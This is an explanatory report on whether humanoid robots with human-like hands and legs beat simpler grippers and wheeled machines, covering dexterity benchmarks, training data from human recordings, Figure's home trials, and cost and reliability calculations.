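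The best recent results with fingered hands involve tools that have to move within the grip. *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation* (2026) tested a new way for people to control a five-fingered hand with 22 degrees of freedom. Operators used a hammer, a brush and a screwdriver and replaced a light bulb, with success rates between 67% and 87% depending on the task. They almost never succeeded with earlier control methods, so the main limitation had evidently been the control method rather than the hand.

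Human steering isn't always the best option, though. *Mana* (2026) trained a controller to handle tongs, pliers, clothespins and syringes without an operator, and it succeeded about 70% of the time. A teleoperator succeeded only about 30% of the time with the tongs, because controlling force precisely from a distance is hard. These rates can't be compared with Physical Intelligence's 52%, since the tasks have little in common.

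No published experiment appears to have compared a human-like hand with an ordinary gripper on the same complete jobs, using the same kind of controller. The closest is a lifting test in *HRDexDB* (Lim, Ha and colleagues, 2026), where operators used four devices on the same kind of arm to pick up objects from a shared set of 100 household items.

| Device | Attempts | Successful lifts |
|---|---|---|
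| Allegro V5 (four fingers) | 539 | 90% |
| Robotiq 2F-85 (two jaws) | 601 | 79% |
| Inspire RH56F1 (five fingers) | 743 | 69% |
| Inspire RH56DFTP (five fingers) | 791 | 60% |

A good hand did better than the gripper, which did better than two other hands. Lim and colleagues suspect that the Inspire hands did badly partly because their thumbs can't move far enough for some pinches. The test may have been slightly unfair to the gripper, because the operators were trying to copy how a person had grasped each object. The objects were also light, weighing at most 533 grams.

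In *A Benchmark of Dexterity for Anthropomorphic Robotic Hands*, Liconti, Zhou and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the fingers by locking some joints of a single hand. One operator did 18 tasks with two, three and five fingers, and then with five fingers that could also spread sideways. Even the two-fingered version could pick up every object in the grasping tests. A third finger made the grip much steadier, but going from three to five added little unless the fingers could also spread. The operator could not use chopsticks without that sideways movement, but handled scissors and a screw thread about equally well with every version. The two-fingered version still had five degrees of freedom, which made it more capable than a plain gripper, though the objects were sized for human-like hands.

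A broader review of 125 papers by Fabisch and colleagues also found that hands with more fingers and joints had performed more kinds of task. The rank correlation was 0.45 for fingers and 0.54 for degrees of freedom, where 1 would be a perfect match. But more complex hands were not significantly better at moving an object in more directions within the grasp. One two-fingered device with a single motor could control three of an object's six degrees of freedom by pressing the object against its surroundings. The link between complexity and task variety may partly reflect what researchers choose to try, since those with an elaborate hand will probably want to demonstrate what it can do.

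Engineers can also add movement to a gripper without adding fingers. The gripper in *Belt-Finger* (2026) has jaws covered with soft motorised belts that roll the object between them. It completed all ten tasks in a benchmark, while conventional jaws failed half the time. *ORCA* (2026), which presents an open-source fingered hand and its software, argues that human-level dexterity probably needs the many contacts of a real hand. That may be true, but many jobs need much less dexterity, and a slightly better gripper might be enough for them.

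### Changing the tool

A robot that can swap tools doesn't need one tool that can hold everything. In factories, a plate on the robot's wrist locks onto a matching plate on the tool, and the coupling also carries power and compressed air. To switch tools, the robot leaves one in a rack and picks up the next. A packing arm might use a suction cup for cartons and jaws for bottles.

Whether changing tools is worthwhile depends mostly on the order of the work. Suppose a pick takes 6 seconds and a tool change takes 10. If the arm packs 50 cartons and then 50 bottles, each change adds only 0.2 seconds per item. If cartons and bottles alternate, every item takes 16 seconds, and a hand that took 12 seconds per item would be faster. Factories and warehouses can often sort their work into batches, but a robot clearing a kitchen table would have to pick up a plate, then a fork, then a wet cloth, as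 a person does.

The robot can also keep its gripper and use it to pick up a tool. Physical Intelligence's metal peeler is an example. Holson's rules prohibited it because the event was meant to test fingertips, but a café could use one to peel oranges. Holson says people, too, mostly use their hands to hold and manipulate tools. The drawback is that somebody has to predict which tools the robot will need and keep them within reach. A robot with a hand good enough to use ordinary scissors and screwdrivers could use the tools already there.

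### Fingers that wear out

Fingered hands also have to be durable, and the published tests are short by industrial standards. The tendon-driven hand in *ORCA* (2025) made 2,250 grasps in two and a half hours without a fault. *PHD-Hand* (2026) reports about 200 hours of tests on a single prototype, but no proper fatigue study yet. The hand in *Aero Hand Open* (2026) opened and closed more than 400,000 times over 90 hours without a cable failing.

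A warehouse robot that makes one pick every 6 seconds for 16 hours a day would reach 400,000 picks in about six weeks. The Aero hand may well last longer than that, because its test ended without a reported failure, but the test only opened and closed the hand, which is easier than gripping heavy objects and bumping into shelves. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) lists durability under industrial use as an open problem and calls for standard endurance tests and statistics on failures in the field. It also recommends experiments that change one feature of a hand at a time while keeping the data and the model the same, which would settle much of the argument about fingers.

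Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics expects robot fingers to wear out and wants to design for it. He predicts that hands will be tendon-driven, with the motors in the forearm, where there is room for motors powerful enough to move the fingers. He also expects a spring between each motor and its finger, to absorb impacts and allow fine control of force. He argues that tendons are the most efficient way to apply a large force at the end of a thin finger, but that they aren't durable, so owners will replace them regularly, like the soles of the robot's feet.

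On this view, a short-lived tendon is acceptable if a technician can replace it quickly and cheaply. Owners of the Aero hand can already replace parts of its 3D-printed structure by printing new ones from the published files. *PHD-Hand* uses rigid and flexible rods instead of tendons, and attributes problems with cost and reliability to the complicated cable routing in some advanced tendon designs.

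In 2008, Holson worked on a robot that had a hand with 22 degrees of freedom on one arm and a big two-fingered gripper on the other. It was very hard to control the hand and to keep all its cables at the right tension. He ended up using the gripper for most of the teleoperated tasks. Learned controllers have since made such hands much easier to use, but the cables still need maintenance.

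## Training data: whether a human shape makes a robot easier to teach

Learned controllers need examples, and robots have very few. Supporters of humanoids argue that a robot built like a person can learn from recordings of people, and there are billions of people to record. If they are right, the human shape might be worth having even where a simpler machine could do the job better, because the simpler machine would take longer to teach.

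### The 100,000-year gap

According to The Robot Report, Elon Musk and NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, believe that the approach behind chatbots will produce highly capable humanoids within a few years. The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg expects this to take much longer, though he accepts in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025) that large amounts of data will eventually produce general-purpose robots.

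He starts by estimating how long a person would need to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model, a network that handles both. Using standard conversions from words and images to time, he gets on the order of 100,000 years. Text alone can account for most of that. A training set of 15 trillion tokens (word fragments) would contain about 11 trillion words, which would take someone about 89,000 years to read at 240 words a minute, day and night.

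Robots need video paired with the motor commands that produced each movement, and the internet has almost none. As of August 2025, the largest such dataset Goldberg knew of held about one year of recordings. He writes that at that rate, a general-purpose robot will be available in 100,000 years.

Many robots can record at once, so that figure is not a forecast. Ten thousand robots working around the clock would produce 100,000 years of data in ten years. Goldberg's *Igniting the Real Robot Revolution Requires Closing the “Data Gap”* (2025), the abstract of a talk at MIT, gives the gap as a ratio of 100,000 to 1, which is a better way to express it. The ratio has also shrunk. In November 2025, Generalist AI reported that it had 270,000 hours, or about 31 years, of recordings of people and robots handling objects.

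A year of reading isn't really comparable to a year of folding towels, either. Nobody knows whether a robot that starts from a model already trained on the internet would need far less data than the internet contains, or more. Goldberg's estimate is good evidence that robot data is scarce, but not of how much would be enough.

Researchers commonly get more training data from teleoperation, simulation and online video. Teleoperation records every joint exactly, but it takes a skilled person's full attention. Simulation is cheap and works well for flying, walking and backflips, but it is unreliable for handling objects because contact depends on tiny deformations and changes in friction that are very hard to measure. Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, including many clips of people cooking or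 folding laundry, but he doesn't expect anyone to solve the problem of recovering precise finger movements from flat images in the foreseeable future.

Robots can learn to walk in simulation, so the data in short supply is mainly about using arms and hands. Giving a robot legs like those of the people in the videos therefore does little to relieve the shortage.

Goldberg's remedy favours task-specific robots. He wants companies to put robots to work on narrow jobs now, combining conventional engineering with learning to make them reliable, and to save the data the robots record. Waymo already does this with its robot taxis, and Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, does it with parcel-sorting machines. The sorters drop a package a few times an hour, and a person helps out. Over four years, the machines handled more than 100 million packages and recorded 22 years' worth of data. Ambi Robotics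 used 20 million images from more than 150,000 hours of this work to train a model, PRIME-1.

That is a lot of robot time, but the robots did much the same task throughout. Goldberg hopes that skills will spread from each job to similar ones, as Ambi's did from sorting packages to stacking them, but making a bed is a very different job.

### From a film of a person to a robot's movement

Humanoid companies would rather start with recordings of people, who already do tasks such as making beds. Turning a recording into a robot skill takes several steps, and each one introduces errors.

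The first is filming, in which people wear cameras while they do chores or their jobs. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes a partnership with the property company Brookfield, whose buildings include more than 100,000 homes and 500 million square feet of offices. This gives Figure far more variety than a laboratory could. But fingers often disappear behind the object they are holding, and video doesn't record touch, which is Brooks's main complaint about it.

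Next, software estimates where the person's hands and joints are in three dimensions. A single camera can't measure distance directly, so the software has to infer it from apparent size:

Z = f × L / s

Z is the distance to the hand, L is the hand's real length, s is its length in the image and f is the focal length of the camera. If the software uses a value for L that is 5% too large, it places the hand 5% too far away. At half a metre that is an error of 2.5 cm, enough to miss the handle of a mug. A second camera or a depth sensor reduces the error, but the videos already on the internet were rarely recorded with either.

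The third step, retargeting, converts the person's movement into one that the robot's body can make. The robot's limbs have different lengths and its joints have different limits, so the software looks for the joint angles q that

minimise Σ wᵢ × ‖pᵢ(q) − xᵢ‖²

Here xᵢ is the tracked position of a point on the person, such as the wrist or a fingertip, and pᵢ(q) is the position of the matching point on the robot. The weight wᵢ sets how much that point matters. The search also has to keep each joint within its limits and prevent the robot from hitting itself.

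The weights matter because a robot usually can't match every point at once. Suppose the person's arm is 70 cm long, the robot's is 60 cm, and the person reaches for a cup 56 cm away. If the software shrinks the whole movement in proportion, the robot's hand stops at 48 cm, short of the cup. If the software puts all the weight on the fingertips, the hand reaches the cup, but the elbow ends up straighter than the person's and may knock over something the person avoided. Both errors shrink as the robot's proportions get closer to the person's, which is the best technical reason to think a humanoid is easier to teach.

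Matching positions also ignores weight and strength. A person leaning over a bed moves their hips back to keep their balance, but a robot with heavier arms could copy the pose exactly and still fall over. Engineers therefore often treat the retargeted movement as a goal and use reinforcement learning in simulation to find motor commands that follow it without a fall. Figure combined the two methods for Helix 02, the previous version of its control software. VnExpress' *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task* reports that the system's whole-body controller learned from more than 1,000 hours of human motion data as well as from simulation.

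Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes that controller as the lowest of three layers. The top layer reasons about the task, the middle one turns images into joint targets 200 times a second, and the lowest handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second. Much of what the top layer has learned would be useful to a robot of any shape, but the lowest layer depends heavily on the robot's body.

In the fourth step, a network learns to predict the movements from the images. It trains on pictures of human hands but then has to work from pictures of robot hands. The recordings also contain few examples of how to recover from a mistake, because people who are good at a chore rarely make one. When the robot makes a mistake, it ends up in a situation the recordings don't cover, which makes another mistake more likely. Even without that effect, a chore of 200 movements, each with a 99.5% chance of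 success, would go right only 37% of the time.

Finally, engineers correct the network with data from the robot itself, which they collect through teleoperation or by letting the robot practise. This can fix much of the error introduced in the earlier steps, but it is slow. When the company redesigns the hand, the robot data may lose much of its value, while the recordings of people remain usable. Correction also makes it hard to tell how much the human recordings contributed, unless someone trains the same robot without them.

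### Helix 2.5 in thirty homes

Figure made that comparison in September 2026. Adcock (2026) announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, where its Figure 03 humanoids were doing chores "without any new training". The robots ran a new model, Helix 2.5, which Figure had first trained on Index, its dataset of human behaviour, and then adapted separately to each of three chores: tidying a living room, making a bed and folding towels.

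Figure gave no credit for partial success, according to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* from the Chinese outlet 腾讯科技. In the living room, a robot had to put away all of the 13 to 15 toys. With towels, it had to fold them completely and put them in a basket. A bed counted only if the pillows and the corners of the quilt were in the top third and the quilt was flat. A trial failed if a person had to step in for safety even once. The model for each chore stayed the same from home to home.

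In a blind evaluation, the robots completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). A model with the same design, task data and hardware, but no training on Index, succeeded 9% of the time, and a sixfold improvement is far too large to be luck. With 420 trials, the margin of error on the 56% is about five percentage points either way, or somewhat more if some homes were easier than others.

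Figure calls the result "zero-shot", meaning that the robot had no training for the test conditions, but only the homes and the objects in them were new. Figure had trained the robots to do all three chores in other places. Index may well have included the chores too, since Figure says only that none of them made up more than 1.90% of its data. Even that share could be a lot of data. 腾讯科技 reports that Index now grows by about 35 minutes of recordings every second, and 1.9% of one day's growth at that rate would be more than 900 hours.

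The same rate makes Goldberg's gap look less hopeless. Thirty-five minutes a second comes to 2,100 years of recordings a year, so Figure would pass 100,000 years in about 48 years even if it never sped up. But these recordings show people, and they lack the motor commands that Goldberg's robot data includes. Learning from them is also expensive. Figure has committed $3.5 billion of computing power to training Helix.

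The 9% is a low bar in one respect, because the model without Index started from random weights, with no earlier training. Helix 02, like many robot controllers, started from a vision-language model that had already learned a good deal about objects and words. So Figure's test is strong evidence that Index is better than no earlier training, but it doesn't show whether Index is better than ordinary internet data or recordings of other robots. In 30 unfamiliar homes, Helix 2.5 did match the success rate that Helix 02 had reached at a single familiar site, with only half as much task-specific data. That is encouraging, though the two generations may differ in more than their training data.

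Figure also says that performance improved predictably as it added human data, the way language models improve with more text. Others in the industry say the model doesn't generalise at all, according to the headline of 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). That seems too harsh, since the robot made beds it had never seen. In one video it missed an object, changed its angle and tried again, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). But it took more than five minutes to fold four towels, and three chores are a small sample of housework.

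The main limitation for the dispute about shape is that Figure varied the data but ran both models on the same humanoid, so we can't tell whether a wheeled robot with two grippers would have improved as much. Figure argues that homes call for a humanoid because a wheeled robot needs open floor to move and turn, and there may be little beside a bed. But this argument is about floor space, and its strength doesn't depend on how much training data robots have.

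### One format for many bodies

The opposing view is that one controller can learn from every robot's data, so no single type of robot needs a huge dataset of its own. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) describes the problem this would solve. People won't buy a robot until it is useful, but making it useful takes data from that exact robot, and the data exists only once enough people use it. Cars avoided this problem because people already drove them for other reasons, and the driving produced data for training self-driving systems.

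Robots differ in their joints and cameras, so engineers have to put data from different robots into a common format before combining it. There are several ways to do this.

| Format | What the network produces | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Hand position | Seven numbers: three for position, three for rotation, one for how far the gripper is open | Leaves out elbows, legs and individual fingers |
| Padded list | One number for each joint of the largest robot, with zeros where a smaller robot has no such joint | The same slot can have different effects on different robots |
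| Separate layers | Commands from a shared network that has its own input and output layers for each robot | A new robot needs new layers, and data to train them |
| Predicted video | Images of what should happen next, together with movements | Predicting images takes a lot of computing power |

With the hand-position format, the network might output a movement of 2 cm forward and 1 cm down. Software on each robot then calculates the joint angles that will put its hand there, which is called inverse kinematics. A UR5e and a humanoid's arm can both carry out the instruction, even though their joints turn by different amounts. In 2024, Physical Intelligence's first model, π0, used a padded list of 18 numbers, enough for two arms, two grippers, a wheeled base and a torso that moves up and down.

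Cameras are easier to standardise. Engineers resize the images and give each one a slot, such as "head" or "left wrist", and the network ignores any slot a robot leaves empty. They also rescale the movements so a large arm and a small one produce numbers in the same range.

A common format lets one network train on two different robots, though the network must still learn how their bodies differ. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023), a collaboration between Google DeepMind and many university laboratories, was the first large test of whether this would work. It pooled more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot, using the hand-position format and one camera view for each. It did not align the robots' coordinate systems, so the same seven numbers could move two robots in different directions.

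At laboratories with little data of their own, a model trained on the pooled data still succeeded about 50% more often on average than the method each laboratory had been using. For robots that already had plenty of data, the same model did no better than one trained on that robot's data alone, and only a much larger model benefited from the pooling. Most of the data came from single arms with simple grippers, so the project provided only weak evidence about robots with fingers and none about robots with legs.

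Later work suggests that training on a variety of robot bodies is useful in itself. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) generated about 1,000 simulated robots, including humanoids and machines with four or six legs, and trained controllers on random subsets of them. Controllers trained on more bodies did better on bodies they had never controlled. Adding bodies improved this generalisation more than adding data from the same bodies. The best controller ran two real robots, a four-legged Unitree Go2 and a Unitree H1 humanoid, without further training. Skild AI relies on the same effect when it trains one network on 100,000 simulated robots.

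Both of those results concern walking, for which simulation can supply as much data as needed. The evidence for handling objects covers fewer bodies. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 folded laundry with UR5e arms, although its training data included no laundry folding on those arms. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that Gemini Robotics 1.5 could do tasks on the Apollo humanoid after learning them only on a pair of table-mounted arms, and that skills also transferred the other way. Gemini Robotics 1.5's successor still needs a few hours to adapt to a new body, so transfer has reduced but not removed the need for body-specific data.

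Physical Intelligence sent robots into unfamiliar homes more than a year before Figure did. Its paper *π0.5* (2025) calls generalisation the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility and dexterity. The company's wheeled robots, which had two arms with grippers, cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. Only about 400 hours of that data showed robots of this type doing household work. In the first stage of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, such as different robots and the web.

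The company gave credit for partly finished tasks, so its scores can't be compared with Figure's 56%. But they show that a robot doesn't need a human shape to do useful things in a home it has never seen.

Dream Labs wants to remove the need for body-specific data. It says its model Dream-1, released in October 2026, can control an unfamiliar robot without demonstrations from that robot. The robot must have two arms and parallel grippers, so the claim covers only transfer between similar robots and doesn't imply that the model could control a five-fingered hand. But the number of these similar robots is growing quickly. Dream Labs points out that a capable pair of arms can now cost as little as $2,000, and cheap arms could be recording data in thousands of places before many households own a humanoid.

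The company calls Dream-1 a world action model, a network that predicts both how a scene will change and how the robot should move. *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) introduced another, which Black Forest Labs first trained on video, images and audio, with an emphasis on video, and then adapted to control robots. It set a record on the RoboLab-120 leaderboard with less than half the parameters of the best earlier open model. Developers of such models hope that ordinary video can teach a network how objects fall, slide and crumple. If so, much of the useful knowledge in a video concerns the towel, which crumples the same way whoever is holding it.

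### Human recordings without a human shape

The case for humanoids depends on the assumption that recordings of people are mainly useful to robots that resemble people. Physical Intelligence tested something close to this in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), treating people as one more kind of robot. Its researchers filmed people doing tasks, tracked their hands, and converted the movements into the kind of hand-position data that the company's two-armed robots, which had grippers, could use.

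The researchers then trained a model on the human and robot recordings together and tested it in situations that appeared only in the human ones. The human recordings nearly doubled the model's performance if it had already trained on a wide enough variety of robots, places and tasks, but helped little if that earlier training had been narrow. The researchers also found that the model's internal representations of human and robot recordings became more similar as the earlier training became more varied.

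This is the most direct evidence against the idea that only humanoids can exploit human data. It also slightly weakens the case for replacing robot data with cheap video, because the human recordings became useful only after the model had trained on data from many robots. Figure's result complicates this, since Helix 2.5 started from Index alone and still improved greatly. A humanoid may need less robot data before human recordings help, but Figure's dataset is probably much larger, which could explain the difference just as well.

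Another method makes the person resemble the robot. In *Universal Manipulation Interface* (2024), Chi and colleagues had people do tasks with a hand-held gripper fitted with a camera. A robot arm with the same gripper and camera then learned from the recordings. There are no fingers to track or retarget, and the camera has nearly the same view whether a person or a robot is holding the gripper. But people have to carry the device, so the method can't use existing videos or record someone working normally. It also can't record anything a gripper can't do.

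Some human recordings can be used without retargeting the arms. Figure reports that Helix learned to navigate cluttered rooms from human video alone. That result is useful for humanoids, but the network was learning routes across a floor, which a wheeled robot could also follow if it fit through the gaps.

### Amazon's model for perception

Robots also have to recognise what is in front of them, which depends even less on the body. In December 2026 Amazon's Frontier AI & Robotics laboratory presented FAR-1, a 62-billion-parameter model. Le Monde Informatique's *Amazon dévoile FAR-1, un modèle multimodal dédié à la robotique* (2026) describes it as a shared foundation for robots that move around and handle objects. It can take in and produce text, images, depth maps (the distance to each part of a scene) and masks (the outline of each object). The images it produces can show what the scene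 may look like next.

Robots have often used a separate program for each of these jobs, which takes more computing and makes the programs harder to combine. Amazon combined the jobs in one network, FAR-1, most of which is a 60-billion-parameter "mixture of experts" that uses only some of its parts for each input. On a test of finding and outlining objects by name, FAR-1 scored 58.1, compared with 54.1 for SAM 3, a specialised model from Meta. Amazon also says FAR-1 outperforms the vision-language models that several robot controllers are built on, notably in manipulation and navigation.

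FAR-1 takes just under 200 milliseconds to turn a new camera image into a short response, or about five responses a second. That is fast enough to choose the next object but far too slow to keep a humanoid upright, so a humanoid would also need a faster controller for balance. The scores measure perception and are not evidence that FAR-1 can control any particular body. A depth map is as useful for a cart as for a humanoid, which presumably suits a company whose warehouses use machines of many shapes.

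### What the shape contributes

A recording of someone making a bed shows the order of the steps and what a tangled quilt looks like, which a robot of any shape can use. It also shows the paths of the person's hands, which are useful to any robot with two arms and roughly human reach, whether it stands on legs or wheels. The movements of the hips and feet are useful mainly to a robot with legs.

The experiments so far suggest that most of the benefit comes from the first two. Physical Intelligence's robots learned from people despite having no legs or fingers, and its wheeled robots worked in new homes with very little data from robots with the same kind of body. Figure's sixfold improvement is the largest reported effect of human recordings on a humanoid, but nobody knows how much of that improvement a robot with a different shape would have missed.

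There is a stronger case that human-like hands have a data advantage of their own. A recording of a person turning a screwdriver between their fingers contains a movement for each finger, which a two-jaw gripper can't reproduce. For a simple pinch, though, the gripper needs only the hand's position and the distance between thumb and finger. Many-jointed hands could gain the most from recordings of people, but those recordings are poorest for the fingers, which cameras track worse than any other part of the body and where the missing sense of touch matters most.

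Figure could answer much of the remaining question by adapting its existing Index-trained network to a wheeled robot with the same arms and hands, then replacing the hands with grippers. Each version would repeat the three chores with the same amount of task data. If the wheeled robot with hands learned as quickly as the original, legs would have no data advantage for this kind of work. If the gripper version learned more slowly on chores that a person could do with the same grippers, fingers would have a data advantage. For now, ease of teaching is a plausible but unproven reason to buy a robot with fingers, and a poor reason to buy one with legs.

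## Cost: one machine for many jobs or one machine for each

A human-shaped robot may be able to do more jobs than a simpler machine, but it also has more parts to buy and maintain. Whether it is worth the extra cost depends on how much work the buyer has, how varied that work is, and how often someone has to help the robot.

### The cost of a completed task

Robots with very different bodies are easiest to compare by what each completed task costs:

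C = (P/L + I/L + M + S) / N

P is the purchase price, I is the installation cost and L is the robot's service life in years. M is the yearly cost of maintenance, software fees and electricity. S is the yearly cost of human supervision, and N is the number of tasks the robot completes in a year.

Electricity adds little to a robot's cost. *Models Matter* (2026), a study in which a robot arm learned to do assembly work, reports a measured draw of 200 watts and estimates the lifetime electricity bill at about $800. Legs use more energy than wheels, but at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the 290-watt difference in the earlier example would cost only about $230 over 4,000 hours of walking.

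The best public figures for a working humanoid come from Agility Robotics, which had to publish its cost model before listing on the stock market. Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, gives the price of the next version of Digit as about $200,000, plus $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. Over the five-year life Agility assumes, the total is about $400,000, or $80,000 a year.

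The hourly cost then depends on the schedule. Minevich (2026), in *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?*, calculates that Digit costs about $40 an hour if it works one shift and $20 if it works two. Agility compares the robot with a worker who costs about $30 an hour including benefits, so a purchased Digit has to run more than about 2,700 hours a year to be cheaper than that worker.

Customers can also rent Digit for about $8,500 a month plus a $25,000 deployment fee, an arrangement companies call robots as a service. *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor* (Rojas, 2026) puts the cost of a rented Digit at about $51 an hour for a 40-hour week and $17 an hour for two ten-hour shifts, six days a week. The rented robot becomes cheaper than the worker at about 68 hours a week.

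These comparisons all assume that Digit does as much in an hour as a person, and Rojas points out that Agility hasn't published how many totes Digit moves. JPMorgan estimates that it currently takes about two humanoids to match one worker. If that is true of Digit, renting enough robots to do an hour of human work costs about $34 even on the busiest schedule, which is more than the worker costs. Buying them would lower this to about $26.

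Much lower estimates usually omit some costs. The consultancy Roland Berger's figure of $2 an hour covers energy, software, network access and scheduled maintenance, but Minevich notes that it excludes the cost of the robot.

### What robots cost in 2026

Apart from Digit's, the humanoid prices in the table are list prices from August 2026, collected in *How Much Does a Humanoid Robot Cost?* (Gonzales, 2026). In May, Hello Robot announced the price of its Stretch 4, a wheeled robot with one telescoping arm. (It is unrelated to Boston Dynamics' Stretch.) The robot arm listed in the table is the one in *Models Matter*, at its 2022 price. For transport robots, the table gives a range of hardware costs, not selling prices, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

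| Kind of robot | Example | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Legged humanoid | Unitree R1 | From $4,900 |
| Legged humanoid | Unitree G1 | $13,500 |
| Legged humanoid for homes | 1X NEO | $20,000, or $499 a month |
| Legged humanoid | Unitree H2 | $29,900 |
| Legged humanoid | Unitree H2 Plus | $100,000 |
| Legged humanoid for warehouses | Digit | About $200,000, or $8,500 a month |
| Mobile manipulator | Stretch 4 | $29,950 |
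| Fixed arm | Arm with gripper and controller | $30,000 |
| Wheeled transport robot | Various | $15,000 to $80,000 (hardware cost) |

When Moulin argued against humanoids in 2025, he put their typical price at $50,000 to $250,000. The cheaper models now cost less than that, and Unitree's H2 is $50 cheaper than Stretch 4. But a low purchase price doesn't guarantee a low cost per task, which is infinite if the robot can't do the job.

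A subscription to 1X's NEO robot costs $499 a month, and 1X offers remote supervision by its staff for chores the robot hasn't learned. At $30 an hour, the subscription covers less than 17 hours of human labour each month, so 1X can't provide many hours of this help without losing money.

Simple machines have hidden costs as well, and the purchase price of a fixed arm may be less than half the total. *Models Matter* describes a $30,000 arm whose complete system cost about $60,000, even though the work required no vision system or custom tooling. Thunder Said Energy, a research consultancy, found an average deployment cost of $130,000 across more than 20 case studies of industrial robots. Even supposedly simple robots need risk assessments, extra equipment and someone who understands the process, according to The Robot Report.

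### Five part-time jobs or one full-time job

Suppose a factory has five jobs, and a machine designed for each would finish its job in 10% of the working day. Five specialised machines at $30,000 each cost $150,000, and each is idle 90% of the time. A general-purpose machine that works at half their speed needs 20% of the day for each job, so all five jobs fill its day. If the machines last equally long and there are no other costs, the general-purpose machine is the cheaper option at any price below $150,000.

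Now suppose the factory has only one job, which fills the whole day. One specialised machine can do it for $30,000. The factory would need two half-speed general machines to do the same work, and they are cheaper only if each costs less than $15,000.

The robots are the same in both cases, but the break-even price differs by a factor of ten because the work is different. If the general machine were slightly slower than half speed, it couldn't finish all five jobs in a day, and needing a second machine would cut the break-even price to $75,000. One machine also can't do two jobs that have to happen at the same time.

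The break-even prices below for each general machine include installation and supervision, and are based on illustrative assumptions. Every machine lasts five years, and the working day amounts to 4,000 hours a year. Each specialised machine costs $30,000 to install, roughly as much as the arm in *Models Matter*. The general machine costs $10,000 to set up for each job, because it needs less new equipment. It needs five minutes of help per working hour, compared with one minute for a specialised machine, and the helper costs $30 an hour.

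| Costs and assumptions | Five part-time jobs | One full-time job |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase only | $150,000 | $15,000 |
| Purchase and installation | $250,000 | $20,000 |
| Purchase, installation and supervision | $205,000 | Below zero |
| All three, with ten minutes of help an hour for the general machine | $155,000 | Below zero |
| All three, with specialised machines half as expensive to install | $130,000 | Below zero |
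| All three, with the general machine as fast as the specialised ones and needing no more help | $250,000 | $50,000 |

When there are five jobs, using the general machine saves the factory five expensive installations, but supervision costs more because the machine works more hours and needs more help per hour. For the full-time job, the general machines would cost more overall even if they were free to buy. Setting up and helping two of them costs $120,000 over five years, while the specialised machine costs $70,000 including its price.

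Better software could change this, as the last row shows. But the row above it shows that software can help specialised machines too. If a shared controller makes each new specialised machine easier to set up, a humanoid has to be much cheaper to compete.

Some learned systems already need very little human help. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a robot that solders motor cables in a factory. During a run of five hours and ten minutes, human interventions added about 0.5% to production time (roughly a minute and a half). An operator still loaded the materials and inspected the motors, and the run was short and covered only one job.

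### More variety, or a cheaper generalist

The table leaves out maintenance, which is a large part of Digit's cost. If each specialised machine costs $3,000 a year to maintain, the total cost of all five is $380,000 over five years. Digit would cost $500,000, made up of the $400,000 in Agility's model, $50,000 to set up the five jobs and $50,000 for supervision.

Digit compares better on cost when the same amount of work is split into more jobs, because each job would otherwise need its own specialised machine. On these assumptions, Digit becomes cheaper once there are seven jobs. This estimate is generous to Digit because it assumes the robot can do seven different jobs at half the speed of machines built for them.

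But any robot that can do several jobs has this advantage, humanoid or not. A wheeled robot with the price of Stretch 4, the same $3,000 maintenance and the same half speed would cost less than specialised machines even if it had only two jobs to do. Stretch 4 is a light machine for developers and may not manage the jobs a factory needs done, but on cost the best choice is still the cheapest body that can do all of them.

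Jobs that change often also favour a general machine. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), a survey, reports that frequent product changes increase reprogramming effort and cost. Suppose the factory's full-time job changes every year. If the factory must scrap its specialised machine each time, the break-even price of each general machine rises from below zero to $55,000. If it uses an arm and pays only for a new installation each year, the general machines would still cost slightly more overall, even if they were free to buy. Arms are therefore strong competitors to humanoids even when the work changes, as long as it stays in one place.

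### Reliability in series

A robot with more joints has more ways to break down. If every joint has to work for the robot to work, and failures are independent, the chance that a robot with n joints gets through a shift is

R = rⁿ

where r is the chance that any one joint does. If r is 0.999, a six-joint arm gets through 99.4% of shifts and a forty-joint humanoid gets through 96.1%.

In a year of 500 shifts, the arm breaks down about 3 times and the humanoid about 20. If each breakdown costs $500 in repairs and lost work, the yearly cost is about $1,500 for the arm and nearly $10,000 for the humanoid. To break down as rarely as the arm, the humanoid needs joints that each fail about once in 6,700 shifts instead of once in 1,000.

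The value of 0.999 is illustrative, and the formula understates the humanoid's reliability in one respect. A humanoid with a broken finger may still be able to carry boxes, though one with a broken knee will probably fall over. But the formula counts only joints, and cameras, cables and touch sensors can fail too. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, says no company has yet made tiny fingertip sensors that withstand heavy use.

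Comparing one arm with one humanoid is also unfair when the humanoid replaces five machines. Five six-joint arms have thirty joints in total, but each arm works only a tenth of the day. If joints wear out through use, the chance that all five arms finish a shift without failing is about 99.7%. If one does fail, the other four jobs continue, whereas a failed humanoid stops all five.

*Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology* (2026) defines a robot's reliability as its chance of working through a standard shift without human help. By that definition, a robot that needs help every hour has near-zero reliability, however good its joints are. For most humanoids, software is probably a bigger problem than joints now, but joints will matter more once robots can work alone for days.

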